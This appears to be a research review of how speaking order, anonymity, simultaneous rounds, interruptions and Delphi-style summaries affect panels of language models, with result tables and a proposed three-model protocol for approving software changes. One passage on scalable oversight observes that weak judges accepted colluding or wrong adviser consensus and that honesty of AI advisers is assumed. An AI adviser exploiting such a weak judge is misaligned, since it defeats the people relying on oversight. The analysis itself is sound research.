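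Hiding who wrote each answer does not by itself remove order effects. A copy that always adopted the last answer on the page would, after the shuffle, switch half the time and keep its own answer half the time, as the theory predicts for an unbiased copy, even though order decided every one of its answers. In a discussion with fixed turns, removing names also leaves the first speaker's main advantage in place, because the second speaker still reads the first speaker's answer before writing its own.

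Removing the labels made harmful switches rarer. For Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, copies gave up a right answer after reading a wrong one 64% less often, and corrected a wrong answer after reading a right one 15% less often. But accuracy stayed largely the same on all four benchmarks, possibly because copies of a capable model seldom disagree, so even a large change in how they handle disagreements barely changes the overall score.

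Choi and colleagues also prove that their model predicts no systematic gain. If all the copies start with the same beliefs, another copy's answer is one more draw from those beliefs, so on average it doesn't change the probability of the right answer. The proof treats answers as votes, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a correct answer comes with a better argument.

Hiding names requires no extra readings, but names can carry useful information. Choi and colleagues told one copy to act as a doctor and another as a general assistant. Without names, the other copies followed each of them a third less often. Hiding the names did no harm here because the two were about equally accurate, but a panel with one much stronger member might do worse without names.

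### Answering before reading

Having models answer independently first protects a panel from anchoring on the first speaker, but the models least likely to change their answers then have more influence. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, pairs of models judged 1,000 moral dilemmas in simultaneous rounds. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on 3.1% of the dilemmas when paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% when paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In these same pairings, Claude changed its verdict on 28% and Gemini on 41%.

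The same experiment shows how taking turns had distorted first-round agreement. When Claude and GPT answered independently, they agreed in the first round on 66% of the dilemmas, compared with nearly 90% when they took turns with Claude first and 40% with GPT first. So GPT agreed more often after reading Claude's verdict, and Claude agreed less often after reading GPT's. A developer's view of GPT would therefore depend on the test format, because GPT seems stubborn in simultaneous rounds but easily led as the second speaker.

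Adding rounds does not replace independent first answers. In pilot runs for their study of speaking order, Xu and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy had largely levelled off by the fourth round, but the first speaker still had a large advantage. Simultaneous rounds also have a drawback. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), it comes in the last step, when someone has to reconcile answers that may conflict or repeat one another.

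### Interrupting a mistaken speaker

A panel of models can still reach wrong answers when its members speak in turn, even after they have exchanged independent first answers. In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate*, Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of Llama 3.1 8B a set of first answers, some right and some wrong, and had them discuss 1,000 multiple-choice questions under three different rules.

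Under one rule, the models spoke in a fixed order. Under another, the listeners rated from 0 to 9 how urgently they wanted to speak, and the one with the highest rating spoke next. The last rule added interruptions. The program revealed a speech one sentence at a time and discarded the rest if a listener cut in. Each discussion ended after 500 tokens (short pieces of text), followed by a majority vote.

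| Rule | One of three right at the start | Two of three right at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, a wrong copy opens | 37.2% | 68.7% |
| Most urgent speaks next | 43.7% | 73.8% |
| Most urgent speaks next, with interruptions | 49.5% | 79.2% |

The fixed order did the most harm early in the discussion. When two copies started with the right answer and the third opened with a wrong one, the accuracy of the two correct copies fell from 100% to about 60% within 100 to 200 tokens and later recovered only partly. But a wrong copy opened every fixed-order discussion, so the experiment shows how much harm a fixed order can do and gives little evidence of how it performs on average.

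Interruptions helped more often than they hurt. When most of the panel began with a wrong answer, 15% of interruptions moved at least one listener from a wrong answer to a right one, and 7% did the reverse. Late in the discussion, at around 300 tokens, interrupters with wrong answers were more successful than those with right ones.

A simple vote on the first answers would have been right every time in the last column and almost never in the middle one. With these figures, interruptible discussion beats the vote only if fewer than about 70% of split panels start with a correct majority. The prompt also told the models to speak up when they disagreed with the apparent majority, which is good advice only when the minority is right. These results come from one small model and one benchmark.

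How quickly the models agree is a poor measure of such rules. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) had three small models forecast how events would affect inflation. The forecasts converged most when a judge model ranked the speakers, usually let the better-ranked ones go earlier and silenced the lowest-ranked one in the second round. Silencing a model with an unusual forecast narrows the spread even if no model changes its forecast. The study did not measure accuracy. Convergence did not differ significantly between models that saw messages from the current round and models that saw only those from the previous one.

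### Two advisers who write separately

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a judge loses if two advisers never see each other's arguments. It compared three ways of presenting their advice, using 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. Two much weaker models served as judges.

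In the first arrangement, each adviser wrote five rounds of argument alone, and the judge read both sets in random order. The second was a debate in which the advisers had to defend their first answers, and in each round both responded to the other's argument from the previous round. In the last, the advisers worked together to find the exact point on which they disagreed, and they could change their minds.

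| Advisers | Judge without advice | Separate arguments | Debate | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Separate arguments beat debate in 8 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set, most clearly on the hardest questions. Theories in which replies expose errors assume that the judge can follow the dispute to a point that is easy to check. These judges probably couldn't, and five rounds of rebuttal may only have made a wrong answer look better defended to them. A speaking-order advantage probably doesn't explain the result, because both debaters wrote each round at the same time.

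The collaborative format did best on average, but it hardly used the judge. The advisers agreed in nearly every case, and the judge accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607, so when they agreed on a wrong answer, nobody caught it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, which oversight is supposed to check. Trusting the more accurate adviser in each pair would have given the right answer 64.6% of the time, more often than any of the three formats, but a supervisor doesn't always know which adviser is more accurate.

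### Delphi panels made of models

A program can run all the steps of the Delphi method with models as panellists. In the most thorough trial, *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave five copies of one model different expert roles and had each write an estimate with reasons before seeing the others'. Another model then summarised the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without saying who had made them, and the panellists revised their estimates.

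To test accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz asked panels to predict how often various AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. For each prediction, they withheld one agent's results and showed the panel the others'. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, predictions correlated with true success rates at 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

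The accuracy test stopped after the first round, so these results support independent answers but not Delphi feedback. The test also depended heavily on what the model already knew. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on one of the three benchmarks fell from 0.97 to −0.22.

They did use two rounds when they repeated three studies by human experts, and the panels agreed with the experts on most quantities. But these quantities, such as the rise in sea level by 2300, have no known answers, so the comparison can't show whether the second round made the estimates better. In these runs the panellists could also see their own earlier estimates for related questions, as the human experts could. This keeps the estimates coherent, but it lets one answer anchor the next. The program can clear the history between questions if independence matters more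 than coherence.

Other model panels leave the same question open. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) stopped after a fixed number of rounds instead of waiting for consensus, so the minority faced less pressure to give in than holdouts on a jury do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used 50 virtual experts in 40 roles, all copies of GPT-4o mini. The roles make the replies more varied, but the copies still share the model's errors.

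No trial has used questions with known answers to compare panels that see a summary of the group's estimates with panels that just answer again. Such a trial could also show a third group of panels a median that the prompt describes as random, to test whether the number itself acts as an anchor. Hao and colleagues' comparison of discussion with reconsidering alone comes closest, and it found that discussion made the group's vote no more accurate.

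### Which remedy addresses which problem

In the table, "models" means someone has tried the remedy against the problem with language models, whether or not it worked. "People" means the only trials used human participants, and "theory" means there is an argument but no trial. A dash means there is little reason to expect an effect.

| Remedy | Anchoring on an early answer | Sticking to one's own answer | Position bias | Last-word advantage | Cascades and conformity |
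|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reading orders, or several shuffled ones | Theory | – | Models | – | – |
| Subtracting an estimated bias | – | – | Models | – | – |
| Training for consistent verdicts | – | – | Models | – | – |
| Removing names | – | Models | – | – | Models |
| Independent first answers, then simultaneous rounds | Models | Models (may make it worse) | – | Models | Models |
| Interruptible turns | Models | – | – | – | Models |
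| A summary of the group's answers, as in Delphi | People | – | Theory | – | People |
| No new claims in the closing speech | – | – | – | Theory | – |
| Evidence or exact confidence with every vote | – | – | – | – | Theory |

Last-word advantage has the weakest evidence, since the one trial with models, by Kenton and colleagues, found no significant difference.

### A protocol for a panel of three

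Suppose three models from different developers have to decide whether a change to a company's software is safe. The following procedure combines the remedies that take little enough computation to use together.

1. The program sends the change to each model in a separate conversation, with the files in a different order each time. Each model writes a verdict, the probability that the change is harmful, and its evidence, such as an input that should crash the software.
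2. The program stores these answers, tests whatever evidence it can, and attaches the results. If the input really does crash the software, everyone will know.
3. It removes the names and arranges the three answers in three orders, 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, so that each answer comes first, second and last once.
4. Each model reads all three orders, every time in a new conversation, and gives a new verdict with the piece of evidence that decided it.
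5. A model's final vote is the verdict it gave in at least two of its three readings. The models don't have to agree.
6. The change goes live if the first votes and the final votes both have a majority for "safe" and no test has confirmed a harmful effect. Otherwise a person decides.

This takes 12 model replies instead of the three needed for a simple vote. None of the trials above tested the whole combination, so the company should first run it on old changes whose consequences it knows. If the final votes are no more accurate than the first ones, as Hao and colleagues' results suggest may happen, the company can drop steps 3 to 5 and save nine replies. Repeating some readings in the same order would show how many changed verdicts are due to chance.

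Several order effects would remain. The three orders balance each answer's position but not which answer it follows, since answer 2 comes directly after answer 1 in two of them. Using all six orders would fix this but require nine more readings. The order of the arguments within each answer stays the same, and three arrangements of the files can't cancel every effect of reading one file before another.

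Using three orders would not stop a model from always following the last answer it reads. Over the three orders, such a model would vote with the panel's first majority, so no answer would benefit from its position, but the model's second vote would add nothing. The program can detect this because the model's verdict changes from one order to the next whenever the first answers were split.

No model gets the last word over the others in this procedure, because none replies to another's second verdict. This also means that no model can point out a mistake that first appears in a second verdict. Disputed cases go to a person, who also has to read the three answers in some order. The program can shuffle that order from case to case, but the person will still read one answer first in each case.
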